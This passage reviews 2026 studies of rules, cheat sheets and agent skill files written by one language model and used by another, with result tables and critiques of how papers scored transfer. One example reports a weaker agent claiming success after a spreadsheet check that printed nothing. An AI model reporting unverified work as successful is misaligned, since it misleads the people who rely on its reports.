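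The lessons come from 50 patients. One copy of a model makes predictions, a second compares them with the doctor's choice and proposes a lesson, and a third adds a rule to the list only if lessons from at least two visits support it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote such a list, and the researchers gave it to the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The table shows the smaller model's percentage score at the first three visits of patients in groups A and B.

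| Lessons that gpt-oss-20b read | A, visit 1 | A, visit 2 | A, visit 3 | B, visit 1 | B, visit 2 | B, visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own list of rules | 66.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 70.6 |
| The 120B model's list of rules | 72.5 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 65.8 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| Its own prompts for specialist agents | 65.7 | 72.9 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 75.4 | 78.7 |

The larger model's list beat the smaller model's own list in five of six comparisons, and the average gain across all six was 2.8 points. The scores had standard deviations of 1.6 to 5.6 points over five runs, so only the gains at the first and third visits in group A stand out from the variation between runs. Prompts produced with TextGrad showed the same pattern, gaining in five comparisons and losing at the first visit in group B.

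The last row weakens the case for having the stronger model write the lessons. In a second version of the method, the model writes instructions for several specialist agents that each look for one kind of clinical sign. With specialists it had designed itself, gpt-oss-20b beat the larger model's list in five of six comparisons. Rajesh and colleagues did not give it the larger model's specialists, so the two sets can't be compared. They also give no score for gpt-oss-20b without any lessons, so the total gain from either model's lessons is unknown. Much of the agreement at later visits is also easy to reach, because doctors kept the same drugs at 85% of second and third visits in group A and 77% in group B.

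Summaries of an agent's runs offer the cleanest test of whether it matters which model writes the text. In *DuoMem* (Hosseini, Bohdal and colleagues, 2026), student models attempted household tasks in ALFWorld with one complete run and short scripts that summarised earlier runs. The researchers changed only which model wrote the scripts, either the student itself or Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights. The table shows success rates in per cent.

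| Student | No memory | Student's scripts | Teacher's scripts | Student's scripts after fine-tuning | Teacher's scripts after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E2B | 2.1 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 46.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 72.1 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7 | 64.3 | 61.4 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 14.3 | 41.4 | 46.4 | 56.4 | 66.4 |

Before fine-tuning, replacing the student's scripts with the teacher's changed the number of solved tasks by +3, +2, −4 and +7 out of 140. Having a memory made a large difference, but which model wrote it made very little. After fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs, the student scored 4 to 10 points higher with the teacher's scripts than with its own. A better script apparently helps only once the student can carry out its steps.

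The fine-tuned scores may be somewhat high because they seem to come from the development set, which Hosseini and colleagues also used to choose their training settings. They label the scores as test set results, but the test set has 134 tasks, and the percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if there were 140, the size of the development set.

### Rules or examples

A developer with solved examples can put them in the prompt directly or have a model condense them into rules. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) compares the two approaches on eight reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read 100 or 150 solved examples and wrote a summary of their lessons. The test prompt then contained this cheat sheet and two examples to show the format.

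| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 87.1 | 2,334 |
| 8 examples chosen for similar meaning | 89.1 | 2,294 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 examples | 90.0 | 2,036 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0 | 42,461 |

The cheat sheet kept about three-quarters of the long prompt's advantage over the short one, with 5% of the long prompt's tokens. The researchers chose these eight tasks because many examples worked better than a few on them, so the result does not cover tasks where extra examples add nothing. GPT-4.1 both wrote and used the cheat sheets in this test. Given the same cheat sheets, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash improved similarly on most tasks, and on the rest it gained nothing from many examples either.

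In the epilepsy study, gpt-oss-120b scored higher at every visit with its list of rules in the prompt than with labelled patient records, with a difference of 0.6 to 26.6 points depending on the visit. In TED, successful worked examples raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 0.4 points, while tips it wrote itself raised it by 2.9. Rules state which details affect the prescription, whereas patient records are long and contain many that do not.

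A written rule can also be wrong in a way that a set of examples is not. In one BIG-Bench task, the model must decide what a pronoun refers to, and sometimes the right answer is that the sentence is ambiguous. The cheat sheet encouraged the model to use its knowledge of the world, so the model assumed, for instance, that a meeting with a director takes place in the director's office. Honda and colleagues found this passage and replaced it with an instruction to ignore such knowledge, which raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%. The fault would have been much harder to find in a list of 150 examples.

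Very detailed rules can mislead a model in the same way that examples do. The study of programming advice compared its prompts with those of GEPA, an automatic method that repeatedly revises a prompt after reading a model's failures. GEPA's prompts added about 700 tokens to the task and the study's advice added 56, but their average accuracy was almost identical. In one problem, Qwen3-4B had to count the words someone might have meant to type if they held down a key too long at most once. GEPA's prompt included a rule from earlier problems to use dynamic programming, which builds an answer from a table of partial results, whenever a problem allows "at most K" special actions. Qwen3-4B followed the rule without recording whether the one mistake had already happened, and counted 5 possibilities for "aaaa" instead of 4. The short advice was to derive the counting rule and test it on a difficult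 case, and with it the model found the right formula. This is a single problem with one attempt per prompt, but the error resembles the copying of steps that long reasoning traces cause.

Short rules can also shorten a reasoning model's output with little change in accuracy. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-weight Llama model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, solve 1,000 mathematics problems. The model then reviewed its solutions and wrote named "behaviours", such as a reminder to count possibilities digit by digit so as not to miss or repeat any. With relevant behaviours in the prompt, reasoning models wrote up to 46% fewer tokens and were as accurate as before or slightly better. This saving doesn't account for the behaviours themselves, which make the input longer.

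Qwen3-32B also wrote shorter solutions with the Llama model's behaviours, so the result did transfer between models in one case. Both are capable reasoning models, so this is a transfer between models of similar ability. The study's other well-known result, an accuracy gain of up to 10%, comes from a model that read behaviours from its own earlier attempts at the same question. That gain is relative to a model that criticised and revised its answer.

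## Skills written by one model and used by another

Tips and rulebooks are included in the prompt with every question, which works while they are short. An agent that does many kinds of work needs more advice, so developers now store it in files that the agent opens when a task requires them. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a standard format for such files, called Agent Skills. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary text. The folder may also hold scripts, templates, reference documents and worked examples.

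An agent loads a skill in stages, as *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes. It first sees only the names and descriptions of the available skills. If one seems to fit the task, the agent opens the instructions, then reads reference files or runs scripts as needed. Li and colleagues, who counted about two million public skills while building SkillsBench, found that the median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long. Loading a hundred skills of that length at once would take up about 120,000 tokens.

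### What curated skills are worth

SkillsBench uses skills written by people, so it measures the value of skills in general. Li and colleagues ran its 87 tasks with 18 configurations, each a model paired with a harness. Skills improved every configuration's score, by 4.1 to 25.7 points, with an average gain of 16.6. The gain depended on the harness as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Anthropic's Claude Code and 11.1 in the open-source OpenHands.

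Skills helped most where a model is unlikely to have learned the procedure in training. The gain was 28.8 points on natural-science tasks, 11.6 on software engineering and 9.7 on mathematics. On one intrusion-detection task, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%. Compact skill files added 19.0 points and standard-length files added 21.5, while the most comprehensive added 0.7.

Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest losses were 7.4 points, or 4 of the 54 runs on a task, so most of these declines could be due to chance. But in the records of the failed runs, the skill prescribed a heavier procedure than the task needed, replaced a better approach that the agent would have taken on its own, or recommended a solver that the agent could not debug.

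Li and colleagues also examined why skills that agents wrote for themselves had lowered their scores. Some agents never opened the files they had written. Others spent effort on writing skills when they needed that effort for the task, or followed advice that was stated confidently but wrong. These agents wrote their skills before attempting anything, so they had no experience to draw on.

### Five writers and six users

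In May 2026, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, tested skills that models wrote after reading records of real attempts. For each combination of a writer, a user and a domain, the procedure was the same:

1. The user model attempts a set of training tasks, and a program records its successes and failures.
2. The writer model reads each run separately and notes what led to success or failure.
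3. The writer merges these notes group by group until one set remains, and turns it into a single skill.
4. The user model receives the skill in its system prompt and attempts new tasks three times each.

The five domains were household tasks in ALFWorld, spreadsheet editing, repairs to real software, questions that need web search, and long sequences of tool calls. Five models wrote skills, namely GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a 35-billion-weight Qwen3.5. All five also used skills, as did a 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 that could not follow the writing procedure reliably enough to write them.

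Of the 150 combinations, 75% gained and 25% lost. Losses were most common in ALFWorld, at 14 of 30, and rarest in spreadsheets and software repair, at 4 of 30 each. The average gain was only 2.3 points. Many of the losses were a point or two, which chance could produce, so the 25% probably includes skills that had no effect. Others were large enough to take seriously, such as the 5.7 points that the smallest Qwen model lost on web search with Gemini 3.1 Pro's skill.

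The table averages the results over the five domains. The last column is the gain that a model's skills produced across all six users.

| Model | Score without a skill (%) | Gain as a user (points) | Gain from the skills it wrote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 46.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
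| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.7 | 0.9 | – |

The models that solved problems best did not write the most useful skills. Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-mini wrote more useful skills than the larger models from the same companies. The contrast was sharpest on spreadsheets, where GPT-5.4 had the highest score without a skill but wrote the least useful skills. Its skills added 1.7 points on average, compared with 5.9 for Flash-Lite's.

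In the same data, weaker models did not reliably gain more from skills written by stronger models than from their own. GPT-5.4-mini gained 3.9 points from its own skills, 1.4 from GPT-5.4's and 2.3 from Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Flash-Lite gained 2.8 from its own and 3.3 from GPT-5.4's, and Qwen3.5-35B gained 0.3 from its own and 0.9 from GPT-5.4's. For both of these models, Gemini 3.1 Pro's skills were slightly worse than their own. In TED, by contrast, stronger models wrote clearly better tips. Every writer here read runs by the model that would use the skill, so the comparison changes who wrote the skill but not whose experience it came from.

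In a smaller test on spreadsheets, Huang and colleagues varied which model's runs a skill was based on. GPT-5.4-mini wrote one skill from GPT-5.4's runs and another from those of the smallest Qwen, and all six models tried both. The skill from GPT-5.4's runs helped every model, adding between 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. GPT-5.4-mini had previously raised Qwen3.5-35B's score by 5.5 points with a skill based on Qwen's own runs, and had lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2.7. The skill from the small Qwen's runs lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points. The test covered only one skill of each kind in one domain, but it suggests that a strong model may be more useful as a source of good runs than as a writer.

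When Huang and colleagues varied the share of successful runs in the records used to write skills, skills drawn only from failures were always the worst. The best mixture depended on the domain. Spreadsheet skills improved with more successes, while ALFWorld skills were best when most of the runs had failed, probably because failures there reveal which commands the simulated house rejects.

### Judging a skill by reading it

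Developers usually have to choose a skill before they can measure how well it works. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to read pairs of skills written for the same model and domain and predict which would work better. It was right for 46.4% of 151 pairs, which is no better than guessing. When the two skills differed by at least 5 points in practice, it picked the better one only 15.8% of the time.

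The content of the text made a difference, but laying it out as a list, a checklist or prose made no measurable difference. In one pair of spreadsheet skills, the better one warned that some programs never calculate a formula an agent writes into a cell, and told the agent to work out the value itself. The worse one gave general advice such as "resolve the contract before coding".

The researchers derived three criteria from such comparisons. A useful skill explains how failures happen, gives specific actions and lists risky actions to avoid. With these criteria GPT-5.4 picked the better skill 73.8% of the time, although this figure is inflated because the criteria came from the same collection of pairs. A better test was to give the criteria to the models writing the skills. Their new skills beat the old ones in all nine combinations, by 1.55 points on average, while generic criteria such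 as clarity and conciseness lowered the average by 0.59.

A skill's relevance to the task also doesn't reliably predict how well it will work. Cheng, Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rank published skills by relevance for 23 tasks, then tested the top five for each task in three configurations. In 16 of the 69 combinations of task and configuration, the top-ranked skill did worse than a lower-ranked one. Ranking the skills instead by how many of the task's required operations they supported raised the top-ranked skill's pass rate by 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points, or three to four more successes in 69 runs.

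### Which models gain most

Weak models should gain the most from skills if skills mainly supply missing knowledge, but strong models should gain the most if using a skill takes ability. There is evidence for both views.

*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for weak models. GPT-4o turned its own successful runs into Python functions, tested them on separate tasks and discarded those that kept failing. One ALFWorld function goes from place to place, opens whatever can be opened and takes the target object when it finds it. GPT-4o wrote 5 functions for ALFWorld and 20 for WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and six models used them unchanged. The table gives success rates in per cent.

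| User of GPT-4o's skills | ALFWorld, without | ALFWorld, with | WebArena, without | WebArena, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2 | 91.0 | 10.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5 | 98.5 | 21.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6 | 94.8 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0 | 98.5 | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8 | 98.5 | 32.5 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 99.3 | 23.9 | 29.1 |

Guo and colleagues stress that Qwen3.5-9B overtook GPT-4o, the model that wrote the skills, by 98.5% to 96.3%. The difference is three tasks out of 134, and GPT-4o scored 96.3% without its own skills and 99.3% with them. The paper also reports gains as relative changes, so the smallest Qwen's rise of 8.6 percentage points on WebArena, from 10.1% to 18.7%, appears as 85%.

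The gains on ALFWorld differ mostly because some models started closer to a perfect score. GPT-4o could gain at most 3.7 points, while Qwen3.5-9B could gain up to 45.5. The gains are much more alike as a share of the distance to a perfect score, at 97% for Qwen3.5-9B and 77 to 83% for the other five models. On WebArena, where no model came near a perfect score, the gains follow no order. The smallest Qwen model gained most, GPT-4o came second, and GPT-4o-mini gained nothing.

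These skills also require little of the model that uses them. A function call on ALFWorld carried out 5.6 elementary steps on average, and up to 33, so a small model only had to choose the right function and name the object. With written instructions, it would have had to carry out each step itself. Guo and colleagues tested plain-text versions only with GPT-4o, which scored 97.0%.

Written skills gave the opposite result in a study by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who built *SkillForgeBench* from skills in public repositories. Each of its 842 tasks has a list of requirements, and another model judges whether the agent met them. Eight models ran every task in the same harness with and without the skill. Under strict scoring, which gives credit only when the finished work meets every requirement, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 19.2 points with the skill (from 21.7% to 40.9%), while the much weaker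 Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 5.8 (from 6.8% to 12.6%). The researchers conclude that skills widen the gap between strong and weak models.

Their loose scoring, which gives the average share of requirements met, does not support that conclusion. On this measure every model gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points, with 5.9 for Opus and 5.7 for Haiku. The strict rule turns equal improvements into unequal ones. Suppose a task has six independent requirements and a model meets each with probability p. The strict score is then

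$$S_{\text{strict}} = p^6$$

Opus's rise in the loose score from 79.8% to 85.7% would lift its strict score from 25.8% to 39.6%, or 13.8 points. Haiku's rise from 64.3% to 70.0% would lift its strict score from 7.1% to 11.8%, or 4.7 points. Converting loose scores to strict ones is alone enough to make Opus's gain in points about three times as large as Haiku's. In relative terms the gains are closer, with the strict score rising by about 53% for Opus and 66% for Haiku.

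The strict score, which is the share of reports with no errors, still matters to somebody who needs a finished report without any, and by that measure the skills helped Opus users more. But it is weak evidence of how well each model understood the skill. The tasks also favour skills in general, because the researchers wrote the requirements after comparing an agent's runs with and without each skill.

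Cheng, Huang and colleagues also report that the model with the better baseline gained more from skills. They ran the SkillsBench tasks with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, each in the Codex, OpenClaw and OpenCode harnesses. Without skills, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Qwen in every harness, and it also gained 3.5 to 8.4 points more than Qwen when given them. The pattern did not hold for DeepSeek, which beat GPT-5.5 without skills in both OpenClaw and OpenCode but gained less in each. GPT-5.5's largest gain, 19.5 points, came in OpenCode, the harness where it scored lowest without skills.

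Their results for individual tasks are more informative than the averages. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some configurations and hurt others. One task is to produce an exam timetable by any method, but its skills put integer programming first, a technique for finding the best possible arrangement. DeepSeek in Codex solved the task in all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 in the same harness succeeded every time with the skills. In one of those attempts, its solver stopped early and the model switched to a simpler method.

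*Evolving to Match Capabilities* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, running seven models on 607 tasks from three benchmarks with human-written skills placed directly in the prompt. Every model gained a little, with no clear pattern across weak, moderate and frontier models. The SkillsBench results are similar. Across its 18 configurations, the correlation between the score without skills and the gain from adding them is −0.03.

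Yang and colleagues nevertheless argue that weak models benefit less, based on 103 of the 607 tasks. On these, skills added 29.2 points for frontier models and 1.2 for weak ones. But a task usually entered this group because the skill had raised frontier models' scores by at least 10 points, and by at least 10 points more than it raised weak models' scores. If the frontier models were already near a perfect score, the same test applied to the moderate ones. Selecting tasks this way guarantees a large gap. The full set shows no such gap, so weak models must have gained relatively more on many of the other 504 tasks.

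The selected tasks are still useful for studying how weak models fail. In 86% of their failed runs with a skill, the models violated a requirement stated in the skill. For example, they stopped after one or two tool calls, mistook an example in the skill for the task, or completed only some of the steps. The models had the information they needed in these runs, which is a reason to have a stronger model rewrite the skill, or build the whole harness, for the weaker one.

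### GPT-5.5's skills in five models

All the skills in the SkillsBench, SkillForgeBench and 607-task comparisons came from people or public collections. In *SKILLREVISE* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote the skills for 206 tasks from three benchmarks, and five models used them. The table shows success rates in per cent with no skill, with a skill GPT-5.5 wrote in one attempt, and with a skill it could revise up to three times.

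| User | No skill | Written once | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7 | 29.1 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.8 | 30.1 | 46.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 16.0 | 19.4 | 37.4 |

The middle column is the fairest test of transfer. GPT-5.5's unrevised skills did not help GPT-5.5 itself, but they added 0 to 6.3 points to the other models' scores. DeepSeek gained the most, and Qwen, the weakest model, gained 3.4 points.

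The revised skills added 17 to 22 points for every model, but they were written with much more help. After a failed run, GPT-5.5 read the record of the run and the output of the program that checks the answer, changed the skill, and let the model using it try the same task again. The process stopped at the first success, so the final score counts tasks solved within as many as four attempts. Retries alone do not explain the gain, since GPT-5.5 solved 33 of 86 SkillsBench tasks when it freely rewrote the skill after each failure and 53 with the full method, in which it diagnoses the fault and protects what already works. Even so, this is closer to coaching a model through one problem than to giving it a skill for a class of problems.

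A further test reduced that advantage. The researchers took 57 tasks on which GPT-5.5 had succeeded and gave its finished skills, unchanged, to the other four models. All four did better than with no skill, but each did better still with skills revised on its own runs. The improvement over no skill is encouraging, but the finished skills had already passed the test on the same tasks, so they may contain details that apply to nothing else. The comparison with the revised skills is uneven because the models had several attempts with their own revisions, which were already fitted to their mistakes.

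### Saved steps and better reasoning

A skill can help an agent find an answer faster, even when it would have found the answer anyway. Guo and colleagues' functions cut Qwen3.5-9B's average run on ALFWorld from 10.8 turns to 3.4, and its cost by 41%. When a task limits time or tokens, saving steps also raises the score, so faster work looks like better reasoning. But in SkillForgeBench, all eight models took more steps with skills than without them, probably because the skills required extra checks.

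In *STARGAZER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects using a problem from astronomy. A planet's gravity makes its star move slightly towards and away from the Earth. The agent receives measurements of the star's velocity and must work out how many planets there are and how they orbit. It passes only if its answer fits the data and describes the right planets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a skill from its successful runs on easy tasks, and four other models used it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

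| User of Opus 4.6's skill | Easy, without | Easy, with | Medium, without | Medium, with | Hard, without | Hard, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 80.0 | 74.6 | 30.8 | 53.2 | 4.2 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 100.0 | 35.0 | 56.7 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.7 | 90.0 | 33.6 | 35.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 26.7 | 48.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to efficiency. Agents had a fixed budget for each task, for example 200,000 tokens and ten minutes on the easy ones, and many ran out before they submitted an answer. The skill shortened the work enough for them to finish. On hard tasks, the agents' curves still fitted the data but usually described the wrong planets, and even the best agents left about 74% of those tasks unsolved. The skill made the weaker models' curves fit worse, perhaps because it steered them to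 a fixed routine that suits a single planet better than several.

The efficiency explanation fits the easy tasks well, but it seems insufficient for the two strongest results. With the skill, GPT-5.3-codex solved about six times as many hard tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about three times as many. Without it, GPT-5.3-codex solved 7.5% of the hard tasks in at least one of three runs, compared with an average of 25.6% in a single run with the skill. Each of those runs had the same limit, so ruling out efficiency as the whole explanation still requires a test without the skill and with a much larger budget. Alternatively, the skill may have contained a better search method, which only GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini could extend to several planets.

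Which model gains most also depends on task difficulty. On the easy tasks, Qwen3.5-Plus, the weaker of the two models, gained 21.6 points and GPT-5.3-codex lost 5.4. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.3-codex gained 21.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus fell from a low score to zero. Whether a benchmark shows the weaker or the stronger model gaining more therefore depends on its mix of easy and hard tasks. A model's unaided score does not predict its gain either. GPT-5-mini started almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the easy and medium tasks, but on the medium ones it gained 2.2 points while Gemini gained 21.7.

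## Adapting the material to the weaker model

Skills tend to leave out what their writers take for granted, and a weaker model may not know it. *SkVM* (2026), a study of skills across models and harnesses, tested a skill for making slides with PptxGenJS, a JavaScript library. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 100 with the skill. The smaller devstral-small mistook the library for a command-line program and kept running the wrong commands. Without the skill, it used a Python library and scored 95.

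A stronger model can rewrite the material for a particular student model. Saha and colleagues personalised single explanations this way, and Teach-Back fine-tuned the teacher on the student's own explanations to do the same. Newer methods adapt agents' skills to the student, and some have the stronger model write the student's whole harness.

### When an unmodified skill does harm

In *Skill Transfer* (2026), Lan, Wang and colleagues took public skills that help a strong agent and gave them to weaker agents in the same harness. They used Anthropic's official skill for spreadsheets and community skills on finance, text search, statistics and data science for the other tasks. The tasks came from SpreadsheetBench (200 test requests from online forums to edit a workbook), OfficeQA (70 numerical questions about old US Treasury bulletins) and DABench (150 data-analysis questions).

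The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. EvoSkill is a rival method that improves a skill using only the weak agent's own failures. Lan and colleagues' method produces the adapted skill. The strong agent is GPT-5.4 for the GPT students and a 122-billion-weight Qwen3.5 for the Qwen students.

| Benchmark and weak agent | No skill | Original skill | EvoSkill | Adapted skill | Strong agent, original skill |
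|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 36.5 | 48.5 | 67.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 67.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench, Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 26.0 | 59.5 |
| OfficeQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 18.6 | 57.1 |
| OfficeQA, GPT-5.4-mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 57.1 |
| DABench, GPT-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
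| DABench, GPT-5.4-mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| DABench, Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 74.0 |

The original skills raised the strong agents' scores on every benchmark, by 1.3 to 8.5 points. The weak agents scored lower with the skills than without them in six of the eight rows. GPT-5.4-mini's score on SpreadsheetBench fell from 48.0% to 39.5%, which is 17 fewer tasks out of 200.

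In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), every model gained 5.5 to 22 points from a relevant skill, and small models such as Claude Haiku gained more than large ones. Most of the gain came from the instruction-following part of the score, which favours a model that has read the skill's conventions.

Lan and colleagues think the harm arises because a strong model supplies, on its own, steps that the skill leaves out. In one spreadsheet task, GPT-4.1-mini had to rebuild a sheet with totals entered as fixed numbers. It wrote the file, ran the skill's recalculation script, and delivered the result after the script reported no errors. The script had nothing to check because the workbook contained no formulas. On similar tasks, GPT-5.4 reopened the saved file and read the cells it had edited. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway*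 (2026) supports this explanation. It describes five failures that led to a change in a skill, all caused by a vague instruction or a step that a model could skip.

### Comparing two runs step by step

To find the missing steps, Lan and colleagues run both agents on 20 training tasks with the same skill and drop any task the strong agent cannot solve in five attempts. A model then turns each pair of runs into two lists of steps and gives every step one of six roles (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other) and a short tag for the specific technique. It labels both runs together so that the same technique gets the same tag in each.

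A program measures how far apart the two lists are with graph edit distance, the cost of the cheapest way to line them up in order. Pairing two steps costs δ, which is 0 if role and tag both match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the tag matches and 1 if neither does. A step without a partner costs 1. For a strong run S with m steps and a weak run W with n steps, the distance is

$$\text{GED}(S, W) = \min_{A}\Big[\,m + n - 2p + \sum_{(s,\,w)\,\in\,A} \delta(s, w)\Big]$$

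where A is a set of p pairs, each joining a strong step s to a weak step w, which leaves m + n − 2p steps without a partner. Dividing by m + n gives a score that does not grow with the length of the runs.

Suppose the strong agent reads the request, inspects the sheet, writes formulas, checks the saved values and delivers the file. The weak agent reads the request, writes formulas, runs the recalculation script and delivers the file. The missing inspection adds 1 and the different check adds 0.5. Dividing by the total number of steps in both runs gives a distance of 1.5 / (5 + 4), or about 0.17. In the paper's example, both runs have five steps and the lowest-scoring alignment totals 4.0, so the distance is 4.0 / 10 = 0.40. Pairing two unrelated steps adds only 1, so two runs of equal length can never be more than 0.5 apart, which makes 0.40 a large distance.

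The distance measures only how much two runs differ, so the method identifies what to fix by checking for five kinds of gap, each with its own remedy.

| What the weak run did differently | Usual edit to the skill |
|---|---|
| Performed a kind of step too rarely or never | Add a required step and state when it is complete |
| Performed a step to a lower standard | Sharpen the instruction, forbid the poor technique, or make the agent discard a wrong result |
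| Took an extra step that failed | Forbid the step |
| Took the same steps in a different order | Change the order in the skill |
| Did not load a skill that the strong agent used | Rewrite that skill's description |

One model groups the gaps across all the training tasks, and another edits the skill. The weak agent then tries the tasks again, and the cycle repeats up to six times. If an edit does not reduce the failures, the next edit must use a different mechanism rather than reword the advice. The final skill is the version that scores best on 30 validation tasks.

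One such repair addressed GPT-4.1-mini's habit of stopping after it ran the recalculation script. The first edit had made the model recalculate more often, but its checks were still unreliable. In one run it read back row 4 when the answer was in row 3. In another, its check printed nothing, and it reported success anyway. The next edit required it to reopen the file twice, once for formulas and once for values, and to check the named cells, the first and last edited rows, a row in between, and one cell that should not have changed.

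### What the edited skills add

The adapted skills beat the original ones in all eight rows, by 4.7 to 23.0 points, but much of this only undoes the harm the original skills caused. Compared with no skill, GPT-4.1-mini gained 33 points on SpreadsheetBench. The other seven gains averaged 5 points, and the smallest was one extra question out of 70.

With the adapted skill, GPT-5.4-mini matched its teacher on DABench at 86.0%. It had been only seven tasks behind with the original skill, and it also reached 86.0% with EvoSkill, which doesn't use the strong agent's runs. For the GPT students, the adapted skills beat EvoSkill's by 12 points in one case and by 0 to 4.3 points in the other five. The two Qwen students scored about 9 points higher with the adapted skills than with EvoSkill's, which had lowered both students' scores below what they got with no skill.

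The strong agent, GPT-5.4, also improved. Its score rose from 67.5% to 76.5% with the spreadsheet skill adapted for GPT-4.1-mini, and to 81.3% with the one adapted for GPT-5.4-mini. The 81.3% figure is not a whole number of tasks out of 200, so that test may have differed from the others. Lan and colleagues suggest that a strong model carries out the unwritten steps inconsistently, and that writing them down makes it more reliable.

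The edits also corrected the skill. The original told agents to always use Excel formulas, never calculated values, while the adapted version allows fixed values when the request asks for them. It also includes recipes for particular kinds of sheet, such as averaging the latest few entries in a row with blanks. Changes like these would help any model on this benchmark. They did not bring GPT-5.4-mini closer to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 led by 11 points with no skill, 28 with the original and about 30 when both used the adapted version. GPT-4.1-mini's gap did narrow, from 42 points with the original skill to 28 with the adapted one.

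Taking the same steps as a strong agent also doesn't guarantee success. The original spreadsheet skill halved GPT-5.4-mini's average distance from GPT-5.4, from 0.227 to 0.111, but the weaker model's score fell by 8.5 points. It was apparently taking more of the right steps but doing them badly.

On 250 questions from WikiTableQuestions, a dataset the method never trained on, GPT-4.1-mini scored 69.2% with the adapted spreadsheet skill and 44.4% with the original. GPT-5.4-mini scored 77.6% and 75.6%, respectively. This comparison has no score without a skill, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4.1-mini's gain again came from undoing harm caused by the original skill.

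### More detail is not a general remedy

The adapted spreadsheet skill spells out much more than the original, which suggests that weaker models benefit from longer instructions. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* by writing the same advice for ALFWorld's household tasks at three levels of detail. The Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion weights did best with the most detailed version, and the 4-billion-weight model did best with the middle one. The 8-billion-weight model did best with no skill, scoring 32.1%. Without one, it often solved tasks in short, direct sequences of actions, but the skills made it explore and deliberate too much.

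Yu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the skills for each student over many rounds of trial and error, guided by a profile of the student's strengths and weaknesses. The 8-billion-weight model's score rose to 57.9%, and the other three also scored higher than they had with no skill or with the shared skill. Testing on the actual student seems hard to avoid, because in the science gateway study the same change to a skill helped one model substantially, another partly and a third not at all. *SkillAligner* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) adapts skills to the task and the available tools just before each run instead of to a particular model.

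### Finding out what a student lacks

Agents also fail because of the harness they work in. The one in *Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026) allowed ten rounds of tool use, cut every tool result to 400 characters and kept only the six latest messages. A student might know how to restock a warehouse and still run out of rounds halfway through.

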